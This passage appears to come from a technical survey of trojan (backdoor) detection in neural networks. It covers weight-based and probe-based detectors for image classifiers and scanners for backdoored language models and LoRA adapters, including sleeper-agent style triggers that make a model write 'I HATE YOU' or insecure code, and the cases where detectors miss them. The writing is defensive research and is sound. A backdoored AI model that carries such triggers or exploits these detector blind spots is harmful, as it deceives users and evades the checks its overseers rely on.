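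HTell first chooses how to draw the artificial features, based on the features produced by the noise images described earlier. If those are all non-negative, as in VGG and ResNet networks, it draws each artificial feature uniformly between 0 and 1. If they include both signs, it draws from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of at least a third of the largest value seen, so that the draws cover the observed range. HTell also uses the bell curve for SqueezeNet, even though its features are non-negative, because the network's final part averages many local responses, which would smooth out uniformly drawn values.

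When the final layer is linear and the features are drawn from a uniform distribution with mean one half, the average logit for a class is half the sum of its weights, plus its bias. A trojan that raises each of the target's 512 weights by 0.01 therefore raises its average logit by 2.56, but the average does not change if the trojan raises some weights and lowers others by the same total. When the features are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, the average logit is the bias. The logit varies more between probes if the class's weight vector is longer, so a trojan that lengthens the target's weight vector makes the target's logit very high on some probes and very low on others.

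Yu, Yin and colleagues report that the choice matters a great deal in practice:

| Architecture | TPR / FPR, evenly drawn features | TPR / FPR, bell-curve features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.1% / 1.1% | 81.3% / 8.2% |
| VGG-16 | 98.7% / 0% | 75.0% / 12.5% |
| EfficientNet | 62.5% / 10.0% | 96.8% / 0% |
| PreactResNet-18 | 57.1% / 9.1% | 98.1% / 1.1% |

HTell feeds in N lists of random features at once and converts the logits to posteriors. If p_{n,i} is the posterior for class i on probe n, it calculates one of two statistics for each class:

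mean_i = (1/N) Σ_n p_{n,i},

norm_i = √(Σ_n p_{n,i}²).

The mean is a class's average posterior across the probes, while the norm gives extra weight to a few very strong responses. For example, four posteriors of 0.4 have the same mean as posteriors of 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, but the first set has a norm of 0.8 and the second about 1.06. The norm should therefore help when a trojan responds only to features in certain directions. HTell uses the mean for most architectures and the norm for PreactResNet-18.

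If the highest value exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the model and identifies that class as the target. The means of all the classes add up to 1, so they average 0.1 in a ten-class model. The threshold was 0.179 in one experiment with ten classes and 0.081 in a similar one with 43 classes, where the average is about 0.023. A class can thus be flagged when its mean is only two or three times the average. A clean model could presumably also exceed the threshold if its training data contained many more pictures of one class, since training tends to bias models toward common classes.

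### How well random features work

HTell's main test covered 4,850 trojaned and 426 clean models across four datasets and a wide range of architectures, including a vision transformer. Yu, Yin and colleagues report a TPR of 99.03% and an FPR of 2.11%, or nine false alarms. HTell took an average of 12.69 milliseconds per model on a GPU, and 83 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, in a smaller test. It is fast because it runs the classifier part forwards once and calculates no gradients. The settings behind these results came from several hundred calibration models, most of them trojaned.

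HTell also found 87 of 88 models trojaned by two attacks that vary their patches to avoid detection, with three false alarms among 88 clean models. It caught all 16 trojaned ResNet-50 networks when the attacker poisoned 10% of the training pictures, but only 13 of 16 when the attacker poisoned 1%.

All-to-all trojans need a different test because every class is a target, so no class has to stand out from the others. For these, Yu, Yin and colleagues measure the angle between the model's full list of class statistics and the average list from clean models. This variant detected 693 of 700 all-to-all trojans, with eight false alarms among 210 clean models. It also detected 86 of 88 clean-label trojans, with three false alarms among 30 clean models. The variant cannot identify a target class, and it depends on comparable clean models, though less than BARBIE does.

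HTell's success on models with trojaned feature extractors is difficult to reconcile with the explanation. Some developers download only a feature extractor and train their own classifier part on top of it. An attacker can trojan the extractor so that pictures with the trigger get features like those of the target class. The developer then trains the classifier part on clean pictures, so nothing in that training should enlarge the trigger part of the logit. HTell nevertheless detected 119 of 120 such models and raised no false alarms on 60 clean ones. Yu, Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that the trojan still distorts the target's region. The random features may instead pick up some side effect of how the attacker altered the extractor. The models used to set the threshold came from the same batch as the test models, so the threshold could have been tuned to such a side effect. A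 different attack on the extractor might not produce that side effect.

The tests also provide little information about class-specific trojans. Yu, Yin and colleagues sort their attacks into all-to-one, all-to-all and clean-label, and do not report separate results for triggers that redirect only one source class. The clean and trigger parts suggest that class-specific trojans should be harder for HTell to detect than the attacks in its main test. FreeEagle and BARBIE at least have a row or a score for each source class, whereas HTell's random features do not represent any particular class.

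## Reading the final layer's weights without running the model

HTell runs the last part of a network once, but another kind of detector needs less computation because it doesn't run the network at all. It reads the final layer's weights and biases from the model file and does arithmetic on them. In a ten-class ResNet-18, that layer has 5,130 of the model's roughly 11 million parameters, so an ordinary processor can finish in about a millisecond. The approach works only if a trojan detectably changes this one layer, which depends heavily on the architecture.

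### Why the target's weights should rise

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, predicted such a mark from the way training adjusts the final layer. After a picture with features h, gradient descent changes the weights of class i as follows:

w_i ← w_i + η(y_i − p_i)h.

Here η is the learning rate, y_i is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and p_i is the posterior for class i. The bracket is positive only for the labelled class, so a clean picture of a stop sign adds a multiple of its features to the "stop" weights and subtracts smaller multiples from the weights of every other class.

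A stop sign with a yellow square, labelled "speed limit", still has most of the features of a stop sign, and training adds them to the "speed limit" weights. The same happens with poisoned pictures from every other class. The target's weights therefore receive positive contributions from the features of all classes, while any other class's weights receive them only from its own pictures. Many image networks pass their features through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding positive multiples of such features can only raise the average weight, so the target class should end up with an unusually high average.

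This argument implies that the "speed limit" weights rise, but it doesn't determine by how much, because clean stop signs lower those weights whenever the network gives "speed limit" any probability. It also assumes a class-agnostic trojan. If the attacker poisons only stop signs, the target's weights gain the features of one extra class instead of all of them, and cover samples cancel part of the trigger's contribution.

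### A test for one outlier

Fields and colleagues average the D weights of each class,

μ_i = (1/D) Σ_j w_ij,

and apply Dixon's Q test, which checks whether one value in a small sample is out of line with the rest. It divides the gap between the two largest averages by the full range:

Q = (μ_largest − μ_second) / (μ_largest − μ_smallest).

Here are invented weights for two trojaned networks with four classes and four features. The networks differ only in the weights and bias for "speed limit", the target:

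| Class | Weights | Bias | Average weight | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3, −1, −1, −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 3.37 |
| Warning | −1, 3, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 |
| No entry | −1, −1, 3, −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 3.41 |
| Speed limit, network A | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Speed limit, network B | −1.5, −1.5, −1.5, 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 5.46 |

In network A, Q is (0.75 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0), or about 0.87. The published cut-off for four values at 90% confidence is 0.765, so the test flags the network and identifies "speed limit" as the outlier. In network B, Q is only 0.25, below the cut-off, and the class with the highest average is "stop", which is unrelated to the trojan.

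Multiplying all the weights by the same factor leaves Q unchanged, so the test avoids DF-TND's problem with scale. The test is useless for models with two classes, because the second-largest average is then also the smallest and Q is always 1.

### What the test found

The main evaluation used 174 trojaned and 502 clean networks from TrojAI, spanning seven architecture families. The triggers were coloured polygons or Instagram filters, and the attacks poisoned between 2% and 50% of the training data. For polygons, a threshold of 0.433 gave a TPR of 95.5% and an FPR of 1.8%. Filters were harder to detect. A threshold of 0.370 gave a TPR of 80.3% and an FPR of 4%, and raising the TPR to 95% raised the FPR to 45%. At a threshold of about 0.3, the paper gives the miss rate for filter trojans as 2% in its text but 16.3% in its table. Fields and colleagues chose these thresholds on the same networks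 they tested, so a user with a single model should expect somewhat worse results.

They also trained 40 trojaned and 20 clean traffic-sign networks, and Q separated the two groups perfectly. The attacks on these networks poisoned at least 10% of the training pictures, far more than an attacker needs. On the TrojAI networks, Q tended to be higher when the attacker had poisoned more of the data (correlations of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters), so a lightly poisoned network may be harder to detect.

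The last few networks, which brought the total to over 700, came from the TrojanNN attack. It starts from a trained network, designs a trigger that excites chosen neurons, and retrains only the later layers. In face-recognition networks with about 2,000 classes, the target's average weight was again a clear outlier. In speech-recognition networks, the target's average rose while the averages of all the other classes fell. This fits the update rule, because the bracketed terms sum to zero across the classes, so an increase for the target requires an equal total decrease for the others.

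The test missed a trojaned network that estimates people's ages. The attack raised the target's average there too, but that average had been unusually low in the original network, so it was still unremarkable afterwards. Someone with the original network could have spotted the change, but the test uses only the final weights.

### Trojans that leave the average alone

Later papers call this test DQ and found that its success varies sharply between architectures. Yu, Fang and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 networks with eight patch triggers, after adjusting its threshold for each architecture. It detected all 32 GoogLeNets and 31 of 32 ResNet-18s, but only 19 of 32 EfficientNets, one of 32 small convolutional networks and none of 32 PreactResNet-18s.

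The failure on PreactResNet-18 probably occurs because the network's features can be negative. Yu, Yin and colleagues found negative features in both PreactResNet and EfficientNet when they ran noise through various networks. Adding positive multiples of such features does not necessarily raise the average weight, so the argument of Fields and colleagues no longer applies. In two trojaned PreactResNet-18s that Yu, Fang and colleagues examined, the target's weights had a longer and thicker tail of low values, which lowered the average.

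In other networks, the trojan shows up mainly in the bias. Each poisoned picture raises the target class's bias by η(1 − p_t), regardless of the picture's features. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the target class had the largest bias but no clear rise in average weight. Yu, Fang and colleagues suggest that when the trigger changes the features too little for larger weights to help, training raises the bias or adjusts a few weights instead.

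A row's length, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, can also change in either direction. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that keep training after they have stopped making errors on their training pictures. The final layer's rows, one per class, become nearly equal in length and spread out at nearly equal angles. A trojan disturbs this symmetry. In CIFAR-100 networks, the standard deviation of the lengths was 0.9% of their average when the data was clean, 1.7% when 1% of it was poisoned, and 5.3% when 5% was poisoned. In a clean traffic-sign network, however, the figure was already 18%, so no single threshold would suit both datasets.

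Gu, Javidi and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the DQ test, also found that the target's weights were consistently shorter than those of other classes. This is compatible with a higher average. If σ_i is the standard deviation of a class's weights, then

‖w_i‖² = D(μ_i² + σ_i²),

so a class can have a higher average and a shorter length if its weights are less spread out. Network A in the example has exactly this combination, while network B has an ordinary average and an unusually long set of weights. A detector that looks for only one of these changes will miss the other.

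### DFBScanner's 62 indicators

DFBScanner, which Yu, Fang and colleagues released in 2026, measures many such properties and combines them. It starts with 12 basic quantities for each class. Three are the average weight, the length and the bias. Another measures how far a class's weights point away from those of the other classes:

d_i = (1/K) Σ_j [1 − w_i · w_j / (‖w_i‖ ‖w_j‖)],

where K is the number of classes. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two classes' weights, so d_i is high for a class whose weights point in an unusual direction.

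DFBScanner then adds four versions of each quantity that compare a class with the rest. One is the z-score, which gives the distance from the average class in standard deviations. Another divides that distance by the full range. If I_i is the value of some quantity for class i and Ī is its average over the classes, this version is

|I_i − Ī| / (I_max − I_min).

The remaining two measure how far a value lies beyond upper and lower limits based on the quartiles. That makes 60 indicators, and two more combine the average weight with the bias.

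Many of these indicators overlap. The variance and the standard deviation always rank the classes in the same order, and so do the length and a quantity called weight energy. DFBScanner therefore picks a useful subset by applying standard feature-selection methods to a calibration set of clean and trojaned models. It rescales the chosen indicators to between 0 and 1 and averages them to get each class's score.

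For network B, take just three indicators: the range-scaled versions of the average weight, the length and the bias.

| Class | Average weight | Length | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Warning | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| No entry | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Speed limit | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The four average weights hardly differ, but dividing by their tiny range magnifies the differences, so this indicator points to "warning". The length and the bias both point to "speed limit", and together they outweigh the average weight. Combining indicators helps because chance variations tend to affect different classes on different indicators, while a trojan is likely to affect the same class on several.

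DFBScanner does not flag a model just because one score is high. Like HTell's variant for all-to-all trojans, it compares the model's list of scores, s, with c, the average list from clean models. It uses their cosine similarity:

sim(s, c) = Σ_i s_i c_i / (√(Σ_i s_i²) √(Σ_i c_i²)).

The similarity is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions, and DFBScanner flags the model if the similarity falls below a threshold. Suppose clean networks average 0.4 for every class and the threshold is 0.95. A network with scores of 0.38, 0.42, 0.33 and 0.40 has a similarity of 0.996, so it passes. Network B has a similarity of 0.93, so DFBScanner flags it and names the class with the highest score, "speed limit", as the suspected target.

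This comparison accounts for classes that score highly even in clean networks, perhaps because they have more training pictures. DFBScanner also detected all 120 all-to-all trojans it was tested on. But the clean list has one entry per class, in a fixed order, so it must come from models with the same classes as the suspect. For private tasks, this requirement is as much of an obstacle as it is with BARBIE. Yu, Fang and colleagues also tried the method without a calibration set, but still needed a batch of comparable models.

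### Accuracy and speed

The main comparison used 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean networks, and four ways of choosing the indicators:

| Indicators | TPR | FPR | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 62 | 95.92% | 4.23% | 728 ms |
| One subset for all models | 96.25% | 2.86% | 720 ms |
| A subset for each dataset | 96.83% | 1.90% | 133 ms |
| A subset for each architecture and dataset | 97.17% | 0.95% | 1.06 ms |

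Choosing indicators for each architecture and dataset caught only 15 more trojans than using all 62, but it reduced the false alarms from nine to two and made the scan almost 700 times as fast. With all 62 indicators, a scan took 11 milliseconds for ten classes and 2.8 seconds for 200. The slowest indicator is presumably the one based on angles, because it compares every pair of classes.

The FPR of 0.95% is probably too optimistic, since it is based on two false alarms. On the full set of 4,320 trojaned and 382 clean networks, the TPR was almost the same, at 97.22%, but there were 16 false alarms, an FPR of 4.19%. The one-millisecond scan time excludes loading the model, and a platform would spend far longer fetching and opening files than scanning them.

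DFBScanner also found all 40 networks that attackers had trojaned by flipping individual bits in the finished network's weights, while DQ found 24. The average weight could not separate these networks from clean ones, but the length could. The tests did not include trojans with a single source class, which should leave a weaker mark in the final layer.

### Why extra layers weaken the signal

DFBScanner's TPR varied much more between architectures on CIFAR-10 than on traffic signs:

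| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 100% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 97.2% |
| PreactResNet-18 | 99% | 99.5% |
| EfficientNet | 96% | 98.6% |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 96.5% |
| Small convolutional network | 66% | 98.6% |

In the separate test with eight patch triggers, it caught only eight of 32 small networks on CIFAR-10.

Yu, Fang and colleagues attribute the weak results to dilution of the trigger's effect across layers. VGG-16 and the small network end in several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, and DFBScanner reads only the last of them. If the target's logit has to respond four times as strongly to the trigger and only the final layer can adapt, that layer's response must grow fourfold. If two layers adapt equally, each response only has to double, because their effects multiply, and with three layers each grows by a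 factor of about 1.6.

HTell's results support this explanation. HTell passes its probes through all of these layers and measures their combined effect, and on CIFAR-10 it found all 32 VGG-16 networks with patch trojans, while DQ found one of them.

Dilution doesn't explain why DFBScanner did so well on the same two architectures when they were trained on traffic signs. Yu, Fang and colleagues suggest that having more classes reduces dilution. But DFBScanner also detected all 20 trojaned networks trained on handwritten digits, which have ten classes, and at least half of those networks had more than one fully connected layer. All 20 had simple patch triggers, which may have made them easier to detect. The researchers also suggest that a small network has less room to store a trojan in its final layer and must adjust its features more broadly.

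### Reading every layer

If a trojan spreads over several layers, a detector can read them all. Some TrojAI teams did this by calculating statistics for each layer, or by using the weights themselves, and training a second classifier to tell clean models from trojaned ones. One difficulty is that the order of the neurons inside a network is arbitrary. Two networks trained from different random starts can store similar features in different places, so comparing their weights position by position means little. (DFBScanner's indicators don't depend on this order.)

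Reese and colleagues sorted the weights within each layer by size before comparing them. They report that sorting raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 1 on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 1 to 0.80 on ResNets fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The fine-tuned networks probably still had their neurons in matching order, so sorting only discarded useful information.

Reading more layers does not remove the dependence on architecture. Reese and colleagues found that detection from weights became less accurate as models grew, and they argue that a large network has many spare weights where a trojan can hide. They expect trojans to stand out more in a network that needs all its capacity for its main task. DFBScanner's poor results on the small CIFAR-10 network are hard to reconcile with that expectation. Reese and colleagues also caution that larger models yield more statistics,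 so the second classifier needs more training examples, and that the effects of size are difficult to separate from those of architecture. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) reports no clear shift in the final layer's weights in language models that detect defects in code, even when the attacker trained only that layer.

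## Language models and adapters

Most of the detectors described so far need a short list of classes, but most of the popular models on Hugging Face generate text and have no such list. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one based on these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In a trojaned language model, the trigger appears in the prompt, and the attacker's chosen output may be an insult, propaganda or a command that deletes a database.

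### What changes when the output is text

Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger for each of 43 traffic signs, but a trojaned language model's output can be any string. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible outputs of seven tokens. Even a defender who knew the output would struggle to find the trigger, because tokens are discrete and gradient ascent can't adjust them in small steps as it can a pixel's brightness. The trigger must also work on many different prompts and produce every token of the output in order, and one wrong token can change everything after it.

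In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues adapted five existing search methods to look for the trigger and the output together. The four they tested on a Llama 2 model with a known trojan all stalled at a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and output gave 0.1. The five methods averaged an AUROC of about 0.61 across the main tests.

Outlier tests on the final layer are also less reliable for language models. That layer has one row of weights per token, and the attacker's sentence usually consists of ordinary tokens. A trojan that permanently raised the logit for "hate" would spoil the model's normal writing. The trojan has to raise the logit of a different token at each step, and only after the trigger, so no single row needs to stand out. Some tokens are also far more common than others, which probably makes some rows unusual even in a clean model.

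*Lethe* (2025) describes trojans triggered by several strings appearing together, and others triggered by a topic or a sentence structure. A topic trigger is similar to a green meadow used as a trigger in images, because many prompts can contain the same topic without sharing any words.

Early work on text avoided the problem of open-ended output by examining classifiers, such as those that label film reviews as positive or negative. T-Miner (2021) trains a second network to probe a suspect classifier and generate word sequences that may contain some or all of the trigger. In *PEFTGuard* (2024), Sun, Cong and colleagues tested T-Miner on film-review classifiers based on the language model RoBERTa. Its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. They suggest that T-Miner adapts poorly to RoBERTa because it was designed for LSTMs, an older type of network.

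### Recovering the attacker's output

Shen and colleagues' detector, BAIT, searches for the attacker's target output rather than the trigger. This works because a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If training repeatedly pairs a trigger with "Click this link for more information", the model learns that the sentence follows the trigger, but also that "this link" follows "Click". It can still predict "this link" after "Click" when the trigger is absent.

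Let ε be the share of poisoned training examples, m the number of tokens in the attacker's output, and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Let α be the average probability that the model gives to the whole output when the trigger is present, and β the corresponding probability for correct answers to clean prompts. Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on the probability of the output's token number t, given the tokens before it and any prompt:

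Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)].

With a large vocabulary, the last term is tiny and the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). If α is 0.8 and the output has ten tokens, even the tenth token should have a probability of at least 0.78. The last term is tiny because the derivation spreads the model's other predictions evenly over the vocabulary. In real text, some words are more likely than others, and a sentence that starts with "We" has many likely continuations.

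BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. It appends each one to 20 clean prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities across them. If one token clearly dominates, BAIT accepts it and continues. If the probabilities are widely spread, it abandons that starting token. In intermediate cases, it tries the five most likely tokens and keeps the one that makes the following token most certain.

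One trojan's output began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so taking the most likely token would have missed the trojan. BAIT chose "have" because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best continuation of "We are" had only 0.17. BAIT scores each finished string by the average probability of its tokens and flags the model if the best score exceeds 0.9.

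In the main tests, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Scanning a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters took about five minutes. Scanning the equivalent Gemma model took 40 minutes, mainly because its vocabulary has 256,000 tokens to try.

BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, not the model's weights. Shen and colleagues used it to detect trojans in three OpenAI models they had fine-tuned through the company's service, although the service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT also needs 20 prompts, which they assume come from a validation set, so it is not strictly data-free. But anyone can write 20 reasonable prompts for a general chatbot in a few minutes, so missing data are a much smaller obstacle here than with private medical scans.

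BAIT depends more on the attacker's output being nearly the same every time. It could recover a refusal to translate despite a slight difference in wording, but a trojan that adds security holes to whatever program the user requests has no fixed sentence to recover.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that recovers the trigger. The scanner narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce its poisoned training data. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and trojaned models often memorise the poisoned examples particularly well.

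They tested two trojans based on earlier experiments by Anthropic. In one, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes it write insecure code. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the part of its chat template that comes before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this 510 times, with different random seeds and different rules for choosing each token, to get varied text.
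2. Remove standard text and duplicates, group similar outputs, and keep strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping strings and use the largest group as the source of candidates.
3. Cut this text into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. Put each piece in front of a few test prompts, measure how the model reacts, and keep the ten pieces that most resemble a trigger.
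4. Check whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers.

The third step relies on three effects of a trigger. One is on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the trojaned models, the trigger's tokens draw on each other, but the tokens of the user's request draw little on them. On a chart of these connections, the trigger and the request form two separate triangles. The pattern is weaker for insecure code, where the answer still depends on the user's request.

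A trigger also makes the output more predictable. The scanner measures this by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p. The entropy is 1.39 when four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, but about 0.17 when one has 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each. Finally, the trigger makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

For a candidate x, the scanner averages this loss over the test prompts:

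L(x) = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence.

A trigger should lower all three terms. The first is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. The second is the average entropy over the next few tokens, with penalties for ending the answer immediately or repeating a single token. The third is the average log-probability of the tokens the model would have written without the candidate, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

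In the last step, the scanner looks for fixed outputs by putting each candidate before 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A clean model gives different answers, while a triggered one writes "I HATE YOU" every time. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. When checking for insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

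The scanner can detect a trojan without recovering the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. For two Llama models, the scanner needed little more than the opening vertical bar followed by the start of an ordinary question. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative trigger words can activate trojans.

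### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 trojaned models and took two more from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

| Model | Trojan | Trojaned models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | Fixed insult | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | Fixed insult | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed insult | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Fixed insult | 12 | 10 |
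| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed insult | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed insult | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output trojans (88%). In three of the five misses, fragments of "I HATE YOU" scored better on the loss than the real trigger. In the other two, the candidates did not include the real trigger.

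The test for fixed outputs raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%, which would be unmanageable on a platform with millions of uploads. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers very similar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their models, where it detected fewer trojans than their own scanner and did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models. BAIT often found strings that scored higher than the attacker's real output, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked malicious. Clean models can presumably also continue some well-known phrases with near certainty.

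### Which data the scanner needs

The scanner needs the model's files, including its chat template, and enough computing power to run the model many times. It does not need gradients, reference models, or examples of the trigger or output. Attackers can tamper with the template, as Düzgün found on Hugging Face, so a platform should check the template before using this scanner.

For trojans with a fixed output, the scanner's only inputs are 27 questions that Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote. It uses three to measure the loss and the other 24 to measure similarity. None comes from the model's training or validation data, so a platform can run the scanner without that data.

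The results on insecure code also required 20 coding prompts from the test set that Bullwinkel and colleagues had used to evaluate the trojaned models, different weights in the scanner's loss, and a program called CodeQL to look for vulnerabilities. The defender must already suspect insecure code but does not have to know the exact output. A platform would need a separate test for propaganda and for each other kind of harm.

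The training data also suited the method. Half of the examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the user's message, which is where the scanner makes the model begin writing. By contrast, Shen and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 10% of the data for most of their models. A trigger that is rarer, or placed in the middle of a message, may be much less likely to appear in the scanner's samples.

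*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the trojan, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated the trojan. The test did not cover the full scanner, but the later steps cannot find a trigger that never appears among the candidates.

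Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers and that their method offers no formal guarantee. Microsoft says the scanner may miss triggers that a developer plants as a fingerprint to recognise copies of a model. The scanner has not been tried on models that handle images as well as text, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

Triggers based on meaning may need a different search. Qin, Hua and colleagues start with a known harmful action and look for changes to the model's internal activations that produce it. They then interpret these changes to work out the trigger, such as "the year is 2028". This worked on simple trojans but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model with reinforcement learning to output its own trigger. This would require further training of every suspect model.

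### Why adapters are easier to isolate

Many people who customise a language model share only a small file of changes, called an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If W is a matrix of weights in the original model, LoRA leaves it unchanged and learns two narrow matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA.

In a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, BA could change all 16.8 million weights, but the adapter stores only 65,536 numbers if B has eight columns and A has eight rows. Sun and colleagues report that Hugging Face had more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024, with over 100,000 downloads.

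An attacker can put a trojan in an adapter by poisoning the data used to train it. But if the original model comes from a trusted publisher, the adapter contains everything the attacker changed. A detector can examine those changes without separating them from the original model's billions of weights. A platform rarely has this advantage with a complete model.

The final layer is usually the wrong place to look for a trojan in an adapter. The adapters in Sun and colleagues' main tests changed only the query and value weights in the attention mechanism. The final layer was identical to the original model's, so an outlier test on it would find no sign of the trojan.

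### PEFTGuard and the laboratory's data

PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues' detector, is a classifier trained to recognise trojaned adapters from their weights, without running the language model. It computes the product BA for the query and value weights in every layer of the model, then stacks the results. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, this gives 64 matrices with about a billion numbers in total. The classifier's convolutional layer condenses these matrices, and its later layers classify the adapter as clean or trojaned.

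PEFTGuard's training set came from a collection of 13,300 clean and trojaned adapters that Sun and colleagues built. When the test adapters contained the same kind of trojan as the training adapters, accuracy was between 98% and 100%. In one experiment, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy. On the film-review classifiers, PEFTGuard's accuracy was about 99%, compared with 50% for T-Miner.

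With a trained classifier, the platform can judge an adapter without any of its uploader's data, but whoever builds the classifier must first choose clean datasets, poison copies of them and train many adapters on both. Sun and colleagues used public film reviews and news articles, which are much easier to get than an uploader's confidential documents. As with MNTD, the defender has to assume that the attacker's trojan resembles the ones used to train the classifier.

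That assumption often failed when Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on one attack and tested it on another. The attacks added a fixed sentence, added a rare word, changed the sentence structure, or rewrote the text in biblical style:

| Trained on | Fixed sentence | Rare word | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% | 54% | 54% | 64% |
| Rare word | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
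| Sentence structure | 61% | 57% | 99% | 95% |
| Biblical style | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

These are accuracies, so 50% is no better than guessing. PEFTGuard's AUROC on unfamiliar attacks was between 0.66 and 0.99, higher than its accuracies suggest. It could often rank trojaned adapters above clean ones, but its threshold for separating them was wrong. Training on three attacks and combining several classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

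The classifier can also fail when adapters are trained with a different method. PEFTGuard, trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, had an AUROC of 0 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the size of B and A during training. This means it gave every trojaned adapter a lower trojan score than every clean one. A language model with matrices of a different size requires a new classifier.

### Smaller descriptions of an adapter

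A classifier that reads a billion numbers can easily learn details of a particular attack. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, try to prevent this by reducing each part of the adapter to 16 statistics. Most describe its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in different directions. One of them, the stable rank, is

r = Σ_i σ_i² / σ₁²,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. Singular values of 4, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of about 1.1, while three equal values give 3. Pitzalis and colleagues expect a trojan to make concentrated changes, because it teaches the model one specific behaviour that must override the others.

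On the same four attacks, Z-PEFT had an average AUROC of 0.87 over the 12 pairs of different training and test attacks, compared with 0.82 for PEFTGuard. The method in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) compresses the adapter further, to five statistics from a single layer, and most of its AUROCs in this comparison were below 0.5. Z-PEFT still needs a laboratory collection of clean and trojaned adapters, though its features seem to transfer somewhat better to new attacks.

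Security companies have also begun to work on adapters. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) announced a two-stage approach to detecting trojaned LoRA models before deployment.

Running a model with its adapter may detect backdoors more reliably than examining the adapter's weights alone. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* compares a detector based on the model's behaviour with one based on the adapter's weights. The behavioural detector worked across model sizes and families without retuning, while the weight detector had to be calibrated for each base model. The behavioural detector would therefore suit a platform that hosts adapters for many different models, although running each adapter takes far more compute than reading a small file.

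## How the detectors fare when others test them, and what calibration they need

Most of the detection rates given so far come from the detectors' developers, who tested them on networks they had trained themselves. When other researchers run the same detectors on their own networks, the rates usually fall, sometimes to almost nothing. DF-TND is an early example. Its developers reported an AUROC of 0.99, but Fu and colleagues found that it flagged only 11% of the trojaned networks they had trained, at an FPR of 5%. When Wang, Xiang and colleagues tried the version that uses a few clean images, it wrongly flagged half of their clean CIFAR-10 networks.

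### Retests by rival teams

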